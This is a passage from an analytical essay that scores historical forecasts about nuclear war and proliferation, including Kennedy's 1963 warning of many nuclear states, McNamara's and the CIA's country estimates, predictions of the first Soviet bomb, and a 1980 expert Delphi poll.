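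The collection is good evidence that eminent, well-informed people made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. It cannot show how often people who made predictions about nuclear war were wrong, because that requires knowing the total number of predictions. Someone looking only for failures could find 70 of them whether there were 80 predictions in all or 7,000, but the error rate would be about 88% in the first case and 1% in the second.

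Forecasters who gave modest odds are missing for a different reason. An analyst who put the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at 10% did not predict a war, so the forecast did not fail when none came. A list of failed predictions can therefore include only people who spoke with great confidence. A reader of seventy such predictions may conclude that everyone who worried about nuclear war was sure it would happen.

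Many of the seventy predictions also concern the same event, and were all wrong because it did not happen, so they are far from being separate tests. If a nuclear war had broken out in 1962, most of the earlier warnings would have looked wise, and a critic could have listed complacent statements instead.

Mueller concluded in his 2018 article that either "we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated". This argument holds against Snow and Morgenthau, but it overlooks people who thought the risk was more moderate. At a steady risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1945 was slightly less than even, so it would not have taken exceptional luck.

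Mueller does have some support from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom he cites. Gaddis has written that in 1950 no American official could imagine that a world war would be avoided. If he is right, optimists were rare, at least in Washington at that time. But this is his judgment rather than a count of officials' views, and optimists are not hard to find elsewhere.

### Contemporaries who expected peace or gave modest odds

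In his *Future of Socialism* essay, Orwell described one possible future in which the atomic bomb and later weapons would cause so much fear that "everyone will refrain from using them". He called this the worst possibility of all, because he thought it would leave two or three huge superstates that could not conquer each other and that no rebellion could overthrow. These states would have slavery at the bottom of society and use a permanent phony war to keep their people obedient. He was right about the restraint but wrong about its consequences, since the Soviet Union proved vulnerable to pressure from within.

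Orwell's odds against civilisation lasting "a few hundred years" were also more modest than they sound. He separated his forecast from his hopes, writing that a doctor has a duty to assume that the patient may recover, but a scientist may have to admit that the patient will probably die. He said he was giving the odds as a bookmaker would. If "a few hundred years" means three hundred and the odds were even, the risk was about 0.23% a year, which gave civilisation an 83% chance of lasting from 1947 until now. Orwell was thoroughly gloomy, but nothing that has happened since is strong evidence against his forecast.

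Winston Churchill was more hopeful, suggesting in 1955, as Mueller notes, that deterrence might lead to stability and that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". His prediction also has no deadline, so it is no easier to score than Morgenthau's, although events have matched it better.

*The Legacy of Hiroshima* (Teller and Brown, 1962) has a chapter called "How to Be an Optimist in the Nuclear Age". Edward Teller had led the push for the American hydrogen bomb. The historian Cushing Strout, reviewing the book for a Caltech magazine, wrote that Teller blamed Hiroshima for a pessimism that had crippled America in the Cold War. Teller scorned test-ban talks and wanted more tests and public shelters. Governments took neither his advice nor Snow's. They banned some tests, carried out hundreds more underground and built few shelters.

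A collection of alarmist errors also leaves out optimists' false predictions. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses*, a chapter on early beliefs about the bomb, cites a claim by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that the bomb would make war impossible. There have been more than a hundred wars since 1945.

A survey avoids the problem of selection, because everyone who takes part, including those who expect peace, answers the same question before anyone knows the outcome. Rendall reports one from the late 1980s, in which two scholars at the University of New Hampshire asked their students how likely a nuclear war was before 2000. Of those students, 44% put the chance at 50% or more, and the other 56% put it below 50%. Students at one university are not a representative sample of strategists or statesmen.

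## Kennedy's forecast of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

A forecast of how many states will have nuclear weapons is easier to score than a forecast of nuclear war, because it can be partly right. The best-known proliferation forecast came at the end of John F. Kennedy's press conference on 21 March 1963 (transcript in HistoryCentral, *Press Conference March 21, 1963*, 1963). A reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests, after years of failed talks in Geneva.

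Kennedy said his hopes were "somewhat dimmed". He kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", the number of nuclear powers might rise from four (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

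People who retell the forecast tend to cite only the figure of 25. Kennedy gave a range and described it as a possibility, and he made his figures for 1970 and 1975 conditional on the test-ban talks failing. He attached no condition to the figure of 25, though he was still arguing for the treaty when he gave it.

### The bolder claim of 1960

Kennedy had used similar numbers before he became president. In his third television debate with Richard Nixon, transcribed in the Miller Center's *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles* (1960), he said there were indications that "ten, fifteen, or twenty nations will have a nuclear capacity", including China, by the end of the next presidential term in 1964, only four years away. In his later forecast, he said "may" instead of "will".

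If "a nuclear capacity" means weapons, Kennedy's forecast was far too high, since there were only five nuclear states at the end of 1964, including China. If it means the ability to build weapons within several years, he was nearly right, since American intelligence agencies counted twelve states in 1963 that either had the bomb or could develop one within a decade. But most viewers would have understood him to mean weapons, because he had just spoken of other powers that might "begin to possess" such a capacity, and he went straight on to the many wars in human history.

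Kennedy attributed the danger to "new inventions". He was probably thinking of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that newspapers then described as a cheap way to get the bomb. No country built its first weapon that way until Pakistan in the 1980s.

### McNamara's secret study

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's 1963 figures to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, sent him on 12 February that year. The memorandum cannot be their only source, because Kennedy had given similar figures in 1960, but it shows what his officials were telling him a month before the press conference.

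McNamara expected that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. With the existing four, that would make twelve, which is between the ten Kennedy forecast for 1970 and the fifteen he forecast for 1975. McNamara thought many more could follow soon after, because the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time.

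For each country, a table in the memorandum gave the number of years to a first test and the time until aircraft or missiles could carry the weapons. It separately rated how strongly the country wanted them. The most important rows are below, with the outcomes added.

| Country | Years to a first test (1963 estimate) | Motivation (1963 rating) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
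| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | First weapon about 1967 |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapon |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Did research, then gave up the option in 1968 |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapon |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapon |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapon |
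| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No weapon, despite later secret military work |
| Australia | Unclear | Low | No weapon |
| Switzerland | Unclear | Low | No weapon, despite official studies |

The other rows cover France, which had already tested a bomb; Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, which had little motivation to build one; and East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, which the Soviet Union would not allow to have one. South Africa has no row, although it is one of McNamara's eight.

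McNamara's table lists 19 countries. Adding the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa makes 23. Kennedy's highest figure, 25, was therefore more than the total would have been if every country McNamara considered, including Norway and Poland, had built the bomb.

The motivation column points to a much smaller number. Of the countries without a bomb, only China, Israel and West Germany had a rating above "low" and could test within ten years. Counting only those three as new nuclear states would have given a forecast of seven for 1973, when there were six.

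### What the intelligence agencies expected

American agencies had been estimating the spread of nuclear weapons for some years by then. The State Department's *OIR Contribution to NIE 100-6-57* dates from 1957, when only three states had them and officials called the question of who would be next the "Fourth Country" problem. Some early estimates were accurate. According to Cohen's *'U.S. knew about nuke plans'*, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1961 that Israel would probably have enough plutonium for a bomb by 1965 or 1966, a year or two before the date usually given for its first weapon.

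Three months after Kennedy's press conference, the main intelligence agencies agreed on a secret estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). The estimate judged that eight countries besides France had the resources to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within ten years: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. McNamara's list of eight had Australia and South Africa instead of Canada and Italy, although Lavoy, who had a censored copy of the estimate, presumed that the two lists were the same.

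For the countries on both lists, the agencies' estimates of the time to a first test were close to McNamara's. But the agencies concluded that there would "not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years". They argued that political determination would matter more than wealth and skill. Only China had started a weapons programme. The agencies thought Israel would probably try to build a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it. They were unsure about Sweden, thought India would on balance hold back, and considered a bomb unlikely in Canada, Italy and Japan. They saw no sign that West Germany planned one.

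Suppose those judgments meant, roughly, that the chance of a weapon within ten years was 95% for China, 70% for Israel, 40% for Sweden, 25% for India and 10% for each of the other four. The expected number of new nuclear states is then 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + (4 × 0.10), or 2.7. Adding the four existing nuclear states gives 6.7 in 1973. The percentages are guesses at what the analysts' words meant, but no percentages could give fifteen, because the total would have been twelve even if all eight countries had built weapons.

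The agencies also made mistakes. They thought countries were unlikely to stockpile weapons of their own design without testing them, except in the most unusual and pressing circumstances, but Israel and South Africa both seem to have done so. They also thought the Soviet Union would not change its policy much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but five years later it joined the United States and Britain in sponsoring a treaty for that purpose.

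Later estimates were more accurate about India but not about Israel. One from 1964, introduced in the National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012), put the chance of an Indian bomb at better than even but wrongly described Israel's leaders as probably still undecided. According to Lavoy, the agencies predicted in January 1966 that only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want weapons in the next decade, and that all three would need substantial outside help.

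Three of those four countries went on to build the bomb, compared with three of the eight on the 1963 list. The later list was shorter and better because its starting point was which governments might want nuclear weapons. Lavoy thinks the agencies underestimated South Africa's ability to build them on its own, although Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, says South Africa had Israeli help.

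### The score

The table counts states in two ways, since Israel has never confirmed its weapons and South Africa hid its own.

| Date | Kennedy's figure | States that had tested | Including states with undeclared weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 (said in 1960) | 5 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 5 | 6, with Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6 | 7, with Israel |
| End of 1979 | 15, 20 or 25 | 6 | 8, with Israel and South Africa |
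| 2026 | None given | 8 | 9, with Israel |

The figures for 1975 and 1979 include India and would each be one lower if its 1974 explosion were accepted as peaceful, as India described it. At most three states had joined the original four by 1975, while Kennedy had feared at least eleven. Not counting Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where Soviet warheads were stranded, the world has never had as many nuclear states as he thought there might be in 1970.

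The higher the probability Kennedy meant by "may", the worse his forecast was. If he put the chance of fifteen or more nuclear states by 1975 at 10%, his Brier score is 0.01, but at 80% it is 0.64. He said the prospect haunted him, so he probably thought it was more than 10% likely, but he never said it was more likely than not. His 1960 claim cannot be defended this way if he meant weapons.

Kennedy's forecast was also conditional. "Unless we are successful" referred to the test-ban talks, which produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty within five months, so strictly his figures for 1970 and 1975 no longer applied. But the treaty seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between his forecast and the outcome. McNamara's memorandum called a test ban "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for keeping the number of nuclear states small. India joined the treaty and then tested a bomb underground,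 as the treaty allowed. The intelligence agencies had also ruled out widespread proliferation in June 1963, before the treaty was signed.

### The countries on the lists

China was the easiest case. The agencies thought its first test would most likely come in late 1964 or later, and it came in October 1964. They were partly lucky, because they had based the date on plutonium from a small reactor, but the Chinese bomb used enriched uranium.

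Egypt, Israel's main rival, had a motive to acquire nuclear weapons but lacked the means. Lavoy says President Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, but both refused. Egypt gave up the attempt after Israel defeated it in 1967 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year.

The agencies expected India to stay on the nuclear threshold while Jawaharlal Nehru was prime minister. He died in May 1964, and China tested a nuclear weapon five months later. India still took almost ten years to conduct its own test, although Lavoy says it could have done so a few years earlier if the government had ordered a crash programme.

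Canada could have tested a bomb sooner than any other country on the list except China. It had worked with the Americans and British on nuclear energy during the war, and three of its reactors were producing significant quantities of plutonium. But the agencies noted that every Canadian political party opposed a national nuclear weapon. Italy had the skills and the money but no public support for a bomb, and the 1963 elections had moved the country further to the left. In Japan the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made a weapons programme very hard to imagine, and the government relied on American protection even after China's test.

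Australia came closer to building nuclear weapons than McNamara's rating of "low" suggests. In the late 1960s its government planned a power reactor at Jervis Bay, partly to keep the weapons option open, but the next prime minister shelved the project. South Africa did build weapons, though several years after McNamara's cutoff of 1973.

McNamara was therefore right about two of his eight countries by the deadline, China and Israel, and about four in the end. Pakistan and North Korea are on neither of the 1963 lists. Both were poor and had little nuclear industry, so an analyst who began with reactors and engineers had no reason to pick them. Pelopidas, in *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies*, finds that over a longer period intelligence services likewise failed to identify the countries that were actually building weapons, yet kept assuming that more and more countries would.

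### Why most capable states did not build the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those states promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, accept international inspections of their nuclear material, and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

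Almost every country has since joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty cannot explain why there were just five or six nuclear states in 1970, because it took effect only that year. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not ratify it until 1975 or 1976. At most, the negotiations may have encouraged some governments to wait.

It is also hard to tell how much restraint the treaty has caused since, because governments that wanted nuclear weapons could stay out. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its bombs, and North Korea joined, cheated and withdrew. In 1963 the agencies had predicted that China would refuse such an agreement and that France and Israel might too, but they still thought its existence would strengthen opponents of the bomb inside other countries. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter says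 that more recent predictions of a chain reaction of new nuclear states pay too little attention to research on why countries have given up the bomb.

Alliances were in place much earlier. Of the eight countries on the agencies' list, Canada, Italy, West Germany and Japan had treaties that committed the United States to defend them, and none of the four built a bomb. China, Israel, India and Sweden had no such treaty, and all but Sweden built nuclear weapons. Eight countries are too few to prove much, and Britain and France built nuclear weapons though they were American allies. Still, the pattern fits the agencies' warning that German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

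Cost mattered less than McNamara expected. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test. A programme making 15 to 30 bombs a year would cost $600–700 million, and France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its whole nuclear programme. A rich country could easily afford a few bombs but might reasonably doubt that they would deter the Soviet Union. Pakistan and North Korea, which were far poorer than Italy or Canada, later found the money because their governments badly wanted the weapons.

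### Whether the warning defeated itself

Some historians and officials plausibly argue that Kennedy's forecast failed because governments took such warnings seriously. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, writes that President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee on nuclear proliferation in November 1964 under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. In January 1965 the committee warned that the world was fast approaching a point of no return and called for a much greater effort against proliferation. Gard credits the committee with laying the basis for American leadership in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lavoy likewise says that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed considerably because Johnson made stopping it a priority.

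According to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, the committee thought that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It also thought other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The superpowers kept adding warheads until 1986, but nearly all the countries capable of building nuclear weapons abstained anyway.

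Kennedy's warning probably did not start this chain of events. He had supported an end to nuclear tests since 1956, so his 1963 warning defended a policy he already held. Johnson appointed the committee about two weeks after China's first test, which probably did more to alarm Washington than Kennedy's press conference remark twenty months earlier.

The policy could also have prevented only so much proliferation by 1975. Without it, Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Italy, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea might all have had a bomb by then, though this is an extravagant assumption because several of those countries had barely considered one. Even so, adding all seven to the seven states that did have weapons gives fourteen, which is still below the bottom of Kennedy's range.

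Sweden is the best evidence that efforts against proliferation changed a government's mind. It was two or three years from a first test, belonged to no alliance, and had a military that had seriously considered building a bomb. The American analysts complained that the Social Democratic government had repeatedly seemed about to decide, "only to procrastinate at the last moment". They expected the pressure for a bomb to grow if nuclear weapons kept spreading and the talks on a test ban or disarmament failed. Instead, the talks produced two treaties, and Sweden signed the second in 1968. But Sweden also had other reasons not to build a bomb. Reed attributes the decision to high development costs, and many Social Democrats had opposed a bomb since the 1950s.

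West Germany gives the argument less support, because most of what restrained it predated the alarm. It had pledged in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. By 1963 it had spent more on nuclear research than any other country without the bomb, but it had no large reactors and no plant for separating plutonium. The agencies listed public opposition, trouble with its allies and the danger of provoking the Soviet Union among the obstacles to a weapon. In 1964 they again judged a West German bomb unlikely, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*. Washington was worried enough to propose a shared NATO nuclear force, largely to satisfy the Germans. The allies never created it, and West Germany still did not build a bomb.

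Taiwan's government did want a bomb. Taiwan is on neither of the 1963 lists, but it began secret work after China's test and continued after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The United States, which supplied its arms and reactor fuel, made it stop work on separating plutonium in the 1970s and shut down its largest research reactor in 1988. Reed says that Taiwan had sold its plutonium to the United States by 1998. American pressure stopped a programme that the treaty alone would not have stopped, and that pressure would probably have been weaker if the warnings of the 1960s had not made proliferation a lasting American concern.

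The warnings may therefore have kept a few states from acquiring nuclear weapons, mostly after the dates Kennedy gave, but they cannot account for most of the gap between his figures and the outcome. The larger reason is that Canada, Italy, Japan and most of the others on McNamara's list never wanted the bomb enough to build it, as his ratings indicated.

American intelligence analysts came to share this view. As late as 1982 they still assumed that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that only the timing was uncertain. Lavoy quotes an assessment of September 1985 that governments' incentives to seek the bomb "have not been as strong as once thought". By then the analysts had stopped worrying about advanced industrial countries and looked only at developing ones. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts from the whole nuclear era and found that most were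 too pessimistic and that independent experts did worse than intelligence agencies.

Current lists of potential nuclear states again include some richer countries. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judges that efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading have been relatively successful so far, and examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential proliferators. South Korea and Turkey are American allies, as West Germany and Japan were in 1963, so forecasters have to estimate how much each government will continue to trust the United States to defend it.

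## Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

In the late 1940s American officials expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build an atomic bomb than it did. The Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb when it tested one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date that the CIA considered most probable. Kennedy and his advisers later made the opposite mistake, fearing that nuclear weapons would spread faster than they did.

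### The estimates, 1945 to 1949

Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, testified to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 29 November 1945. He said a nation working in complete secrecy could produce a bomb in 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", or in five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. He avoided naming the Soviet Union, though one senator complained that anyone could identify the country by elimination. When the chairman, Brien McMahon, called the figure a guess, Groves agreed and added that the right answer might be 40 or 50 years.

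Several of the scientists who had worked for him expected a much shorter wait. In June 1945 a committee of them in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the secretary of war not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (1945) said that, once the United States had revealed the weapon, other nations might make up for the American head start within three or four years, though catching up fully could take them eight to ten. The Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

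Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz believed that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing any secrets, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. They discussed the question in *One World or None* (1946), a book for the public by Compton, Bohr and colleagues.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the official estimates from 1946 onward. The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947, first estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but warned that this was "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947 it doubted that the Soviets would have a bomb before 1953 and was almost certain that they could not have one before 1951.

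In July 1948, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a new estimate. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) put the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb had started up in June 1948.

On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the analysts again gave 1953 as the date for a Soviet bomb. They repeated that date on 20 September, as Burr (2009) notes, although on 3 September an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

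| Forecaster | When made | Date forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | August 1948 to August 1949 | 0 to 1 too early |
| Groves, for a country working alone | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 too late |
| Groves, for a country with foreign help | November 1945 | Late 1950 to late 1952 | 1.3 to 3.3 too late |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | About 1.5 too late |
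| Office of Reports and Estimates | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 0.3 to 4.3 too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 1.3 too late |
| CIA, earliest possible date | July 1948 | Mid-1950 | 0.8 too late |
| CIA, most probable date | July 1948, repeated until September 1949 | Mid-1953 | 3.8 too late |

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the agency's estimate had been off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which he had described to Truman as a remote possibility. McMahon replied by reading the 1953 date aloud. Taken literally, an "earliest possible" date of mid-1950 implies zero probability of a bomb in 1949, so its log score is infinite, as it is for Snow's certainty of disaster. If the analysts would have allowed a 5% chance of a bomb by then, the Brier score is 0.90 and the log score is 3.0.

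Other guesses varied even more. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that many scientists predicted 1952, the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted the mid- to late 1950s, and a few people predicted 1970. It credits only the Air Force with the correct date. This seems to conflict with Hillenkoetter's memorandum, which records that Air Force intelligence had agreed with the estimate of mid-1953.

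Scientists' estimates could also be far too short. At the hearing, Groves dismissed a press report that a distinguished foreigner had said any nation could get the bomb in six months. McMahon identified the foreigner as the physicist Mark Oliphant.

### Uranium

The official estimates were too late mainly because the analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In a secret letter of 3 December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the United States, Britain and their partners controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He judged Russian ores far inferior, and probably unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin was willing to disregard the costs.

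Better evidence came in December 1946, when a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while all of American industry made three to five tons of calcium a year. Steury says the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

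In June 1947 the analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the Soviet Union could not be running such a programme because they estimated that its uranium reserves were too small to supply it. They based that estimate on pre-war geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals and stripping uranium from mines abroad. A State Department note on the joint intelligence estimate of July 1949 put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from abroad, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

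Even the low estimates of Soviet uranium do not clearly support a late date for the first bomb. Groves had assumed in his letter that an atomic project needed a working stock of about 100 tons, and analysts in 1947 believed that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide. A supply that small would limit the number of bombs, but it need not have delayed the first.

Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but this method would have come close with the right starting date. They reasoned that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor in June 1947, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had then needed two years and seven months to reach their first test, which gave January 1950 for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946. Counting from that day, the same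 interval ends in early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. The match is partly luck, since Soviet handicaps and advantages happened to roughly cancel out. But the analysts treated this calculation as the worst case and put their best guess more than three years later.

They also misread the type of reactor. The note of July 1949 cites definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. It estimates that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could have no bomb before mid-1951. The analysts had "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite, the alternative, but this meant very little because the security police ran the whole Soviet programme. The plutonium came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The estimated dates were too late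 even though the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The State Department said they assumed this because military planners wanted the estimates to err on the side of safety.

### Industry and espionage

Groves had based his estimate less on ore than on factories and managers. He told the senators that the plutonium works at Hanford had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, that at least half of them needed special know-how, and that American industry had taken over 18 months to learn some of it. People who knew other countries had told him that managers there would never dare to make the mistakes such a project required.

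He had real experience, but he seems to have drawn too much from it. He estimated that the United States, starting again from nothing but with what it now knew, would need two years to build a bomb, or three to four if it used only one of its several processes for making bomb material. The Soviet Union concentrated on plutonium for its first bomb and took four years. His estimate for an American effort was therefore close to the time the Soviets needed, but he had multiplied it by about five to allow for their weaker industry. A country with weaker industry can still produce one bomb if its government gives the project priority over everything else, and the Soviets also had German specialists helping them make uranium metal.

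Espionage widened the gap between the predicted and actual dates of the Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two in total. Steury shows that the CIA's analysts still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

Without the spies, the first Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two to three years too late, and Groves's estimate for a country working alone would have been nine to fifteen years too late. The Franck committee's estimate would have been at least a year too early. Bethe and Seitz's estimate of five years, the one that explicitly assumed no theft, would have been the most accurate.

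### What the scientists reasoned from

The scientists knew less than the CIA about Soviet mines and laboratories, so they based their estimates on how long the work had taken the United States. Franck's committee wrote, in the uncensored text on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, that the first stage of producing nuclear explosives had taken the country roughly three years under wartime pressure. The committee added that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years.

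They judged the Soviet uranium supply from a rough prior probability, whereas the CIA used a survey. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land by their estimate, and they thought it very unlikely that such a large country would have no big deposits. They also noted that the old Czechoslovak mines were outside Western control.

FAS's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) describes the atomic scientists' general view that there was no secret to protect and that any technically advanced nation with enough resources could repeat the work. The explosion at Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, which had been the most expensive question to settle.

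The committee also had a motive for expecting a short monopoly, because the case for international control was urgent if the Soviets would have the bomb within a few years. Its estimate was accurate, but this motive is a reason not to credit that to calculation alone. The committee's other figure, for how long the Soviets would take to catch up, was much too short. Ten years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union had about 200 warheads and the United States about 2,400, and the Soviet stockpile did not match the American one until the late 1970s.

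### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of catastrophe

Franck's committee also wrote that a nuclear arms race was "likely to lead" to war, and that a rival afraid of being outgunned might find the temptation to strike first overwhelming. The same people, in the same document, were therefore nearly right about when another country could have the bomb and too gloomy about what would follow. (They said "likely", so a Cold War without a nuclear war counts against them much less than it does against Snow.)

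People forecasting a capability, such as the Soviet bomb, assume that someone is trying to build it and estimate how long the work will take. That depends largely on physics and engineering, earlier projects offer a comparison, and a wrong forecast is usually off by some number of years. Forecasting a war requires predicting what governments will choose to do when each is watching the other and knows how much harm a war would do, and the war may never happen. Anyone who cites the nuclear record against other warnings, including those about AI, needs to say which kind of forecast was wrong.

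American officials went from one error to the other within a year or so. *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2013), drawing on work by the historian Matthew Connelly and his students, recounts that after the Soviet test, intelligence analysts tried to identify when the Soviet Union would feel strong enough for a surprise attack. In late 1950 the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, put that moment just eight months away. When the Soviet archives opened, scholars found no plans for a surprise attack on the United States.

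The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was years off in its estimate of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. Its most consistent message in the late 1940s, however, was that Soviet moves, even menacing ones, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. It then failed to foresee the Korean War.

The two tasks overlap, because a country gains a capability only if it works on it. Groves told the senators that he knew of no country pursuing the bomb with anything like American vigour. But Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme in August 1945. The same kind of estimate comes out too early for a government in less of a hurry, as McNamara's did for India in 1963.

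The Soviet case shows that forecasters can expect a capability too late and be too pessimistic about its use, but one case can't show that they usually do so. The late estimates in the table are not independent tests, because the British and American analysts made the same assumption about uranium and most of the American agencies signed the same document. Experts sometimes overestimate a rival, too. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Franck's committee recalled living in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, though Germany never built a working reactor.

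## Expert polls on nuclear war and proliferation since 1980

Polls of experts avoid the selection problem in Mueller's collection of failed predictions. The American magazine *Next* published an early one in 1980. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the magazine asked 32 "internationally recognized nuclear armament and military experts" who would get the bomb and how likely a nuclear war was.

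*Next* used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers devised in the 1950s as a substitute for committees, where senior or forceful members can sway the rest. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, and then ask the same or similar questions again. Experts can change their answers, and the organisers often ask those far from the median to explain their reasoning. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds or once the answers stop changing.

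Showing panel members a summary of each other's answers tends to bring their answers closer together, without necessarily making them more accurate. If most members start from the same mistaken assumption, they see in the summary that others share it and are reassured. The panel's final answers are therefore safer to treat as one forecast than as 32 independent ones.

### The eight countries

The panel expected eight countries to have nuclear weapons within ten years, which means by the end of 1990.

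| Country | Position in 1980 | Position by the end of 1990 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Had undeclared weapons | Had undeclared weapons | Right, but already true |
| South Africa | Had probably built its first weapon | Had built six and decided to dismantle them | Right, but probably already true |
| Pakistan | Was building an enrichment plant | Could probably assemble a weapon | Right on possession, wrong on tests |
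| Iraq | Was waiting for a French reactor | No weapon, but a secret enrichment programme | Wrong |
| South Korea | Had dropped a secret programme under American pressure | No weapon | Wrong |
| Taiwan | Had stopped separating plutonium under American pressure | No weapon | Wrong |
| Argentina | Was secretly building an enrichment plant | No weapon | Wrong |
| Brazil | Was starting secret military work | No weapon | Wrong |

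Pakistan had still not tested a weapon, but in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that it had no nuclear device. Three of the eight predictions were right if Pakistan counts, but none were if a country has to test a weapon to count.

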